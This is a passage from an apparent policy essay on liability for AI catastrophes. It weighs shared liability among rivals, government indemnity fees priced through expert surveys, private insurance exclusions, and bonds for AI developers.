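The objection Friedman takes most seriously is moral hazard, meaning that a company may take greater risks if it expects others to pay for them. His main reply is that rivals should pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own money. The company then loses everything it would have lost under ordinary liability, so it has no extra reason to be careless. He adds that when a bankrupt company cannot pay, its victims already bear the loss, and they have no means of supervising the company, while its rivals do.

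He is less sure that the law should always require bankruptcy first. The company might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous competitor might buy its assets and hire its staff. Rivals' contributions could instead begin above a fixed sum, perhaps as loans the company had to repay. This would keep the company in business but weaken the reply to the objection, because the company's owners would no longer lose everything.

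A second weakness is how the companies divide the bill. Friedman wants riskier companies to pay more, and suggests estimating risk from factors such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI. These mostly measure size. A company that doubled its safety testing would owe as much as before, so the formula would give it little reason to test more. Friedman also acknowledges that shared liability has no effect if courts rarely find the first company liable.

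### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes requiring developers that train models above a certain level of computing power to buy an indemnity from the government, under which the government would take over their liability for disasters too large to insure. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, based on how dangerous experts thought it was, before anything went wrong.

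If a run had a 0.2% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $10 billion. The $3 billion precaution would halve the fee, so the developer would take it. The fee would work even though the developer could never pay $5 trillion, because it only has to pay $10 billion. A developer that could not afford even that would have to give up the run.

Governments have sold this kind of cover before, including to American nuclear plants, where the fee was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number. Trout points out that an operator could lower this fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully. His proposal therefore depends on measuring a model's danger well, but the people who know most about the model usually work for the company that has to pay the fee.

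A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do. It would estimate the probabilities by regularly surveying experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. For example, if the experts predict that 25% of their colleagues will say a risk is above 1%, and 40% do, those who said so receive a bonus. When enough of the others answer honestly, an expert can expect to earn the most by being honest too.

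Developers would have an incentive to understate the danger to reduce their fees. If they could persuade the government that the probability was 0.02%, the fee in the example would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion, and no likely survey bonus would outweigh that saving. To counter this, Trout proposes making the bonuses much larger, surveying many more independent experts than developers, and ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. He would also fine developers that coordinated their answers and reward whistleblowers.

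Ignoring a developer's own answers creates a different temptation, which is to misstate the risk of rivals' models. Trout notes that developers could keep everyone's fees low by agreeing to understate the danger, but that each could raise its competitors' fees by breaking the agreement. In a close race, a developer might go further and exaggerate the risk of a rival's model. The independent experts' answers would have to outweigh this exaggeration as well. Honest estimates can also be wrong. If the experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten, the fees they recommend will too, and a precaution lowers the fee only if the experts know about it and believe that it works.

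Trout prefers his scheme to punitive damages for near misses partly because developers would know the price before they started training. The scheme would also raise money, which he wants to spend on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more when a project had many supporters. Under the usual matching formula, a project given $1 million by each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one given $4 million by a single developer would get no public money. This favours research useful to the whole industry, but it also gives companies a reason to disguise one contribution as several.

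No government can compensate anyone after human extinction, so for disasters of that size the "indemnity" is in effect a tax on danger, as Trout accepts. It could still make developers more careful if someone were willing to put a price on the loss.

### Insurance and bonds

A more familiar policy would require developers to buy private insurance. The insurer, with its own money at stake, could charge careless developers more. In the earlier example of a 5% chance of a $10 billion accident, full cover would cost about $500 million plus the insurer's expenses. A precaution that halved the risk would save the developer about $250 million in premiums if the insurer could observe the precaution. If the insurer charged every developer the same, insurance would weaken the incentive to take precautions, because developers would no longer fear losing $10 billion.

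In 2026, insurers were reducing their coverage of AI risk. Many ordinary policies had covered it without mentioning it, because nothing in them excluded it. In January, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional clauses that exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, many leading insurers have filed to adopt these clauses, and the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from the use or development of AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described the same trend in August.

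One reason is that a single fault can produce many claims. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* compares an employee's bad email, which reaches one customer, with a chatbot's bad answer, which may reach thousands. Insurers make money by pooling losses that happen separately, but copies of one model can all go wrong together.

The exclusions affect businesses that use AI as well as the companies that develop it. A hospital that has lost its insurance cover may be willing to pay more for a safer model, if it can tell which one is safer, or may insist that the developer share any losses.

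Specialist cover exists but is small. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Insurers specialising in AI think the largest developers are accumulating potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says those developers want to buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some people in the industry want the government to provide a backstop.

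A law requiring $10 billion of private insurance would therefore be close to a ban at present. A law requiring only $50 million would be easy to obey, but the insurance would cover 0.5% of a $10 billion accident. This smaller requirement might still have some value, because insurers often test an AI system before they agree to cover it. Hindustan Times describes this as a kind of audit, and a developer that failed it would struggle to reassure investors. But an insurer that can lose at most $50 million has no financial reason to look for dangers that would cost $5 trillion.

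A developer can post a bond without waiting for the insurance market to grow. The developer sets money aside before the race and loses it if a regulator finds that it skipped precautions. The regulator could take the bond whether or not the developer had suffered a setback, which solves the problem of collecting a fine from a company that has already ruined itself. In the short race with a 60% setback risk and a 50% chance of detection, a bond of just over 4,030, or 40% of the prize, would make taking precautions the better choice even against a rival that skips them.

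A large company could find such a sum more easily than a start-up, which would need a guarantor. The guarantor would want to know how careful the start-up was before risking its own money, and might refuse. When Texas introduced bonds for oil drillers, many of the smallest firms left the industry. If small developers left an AI race in the same way, there would be fewer competitors, which would lower the setback risk needed to keep the rest careful. But the largest developers would also be protected from new rivals. A bond of 40% of the prize would still be far too small to pay for a disaster costing many times the prize.
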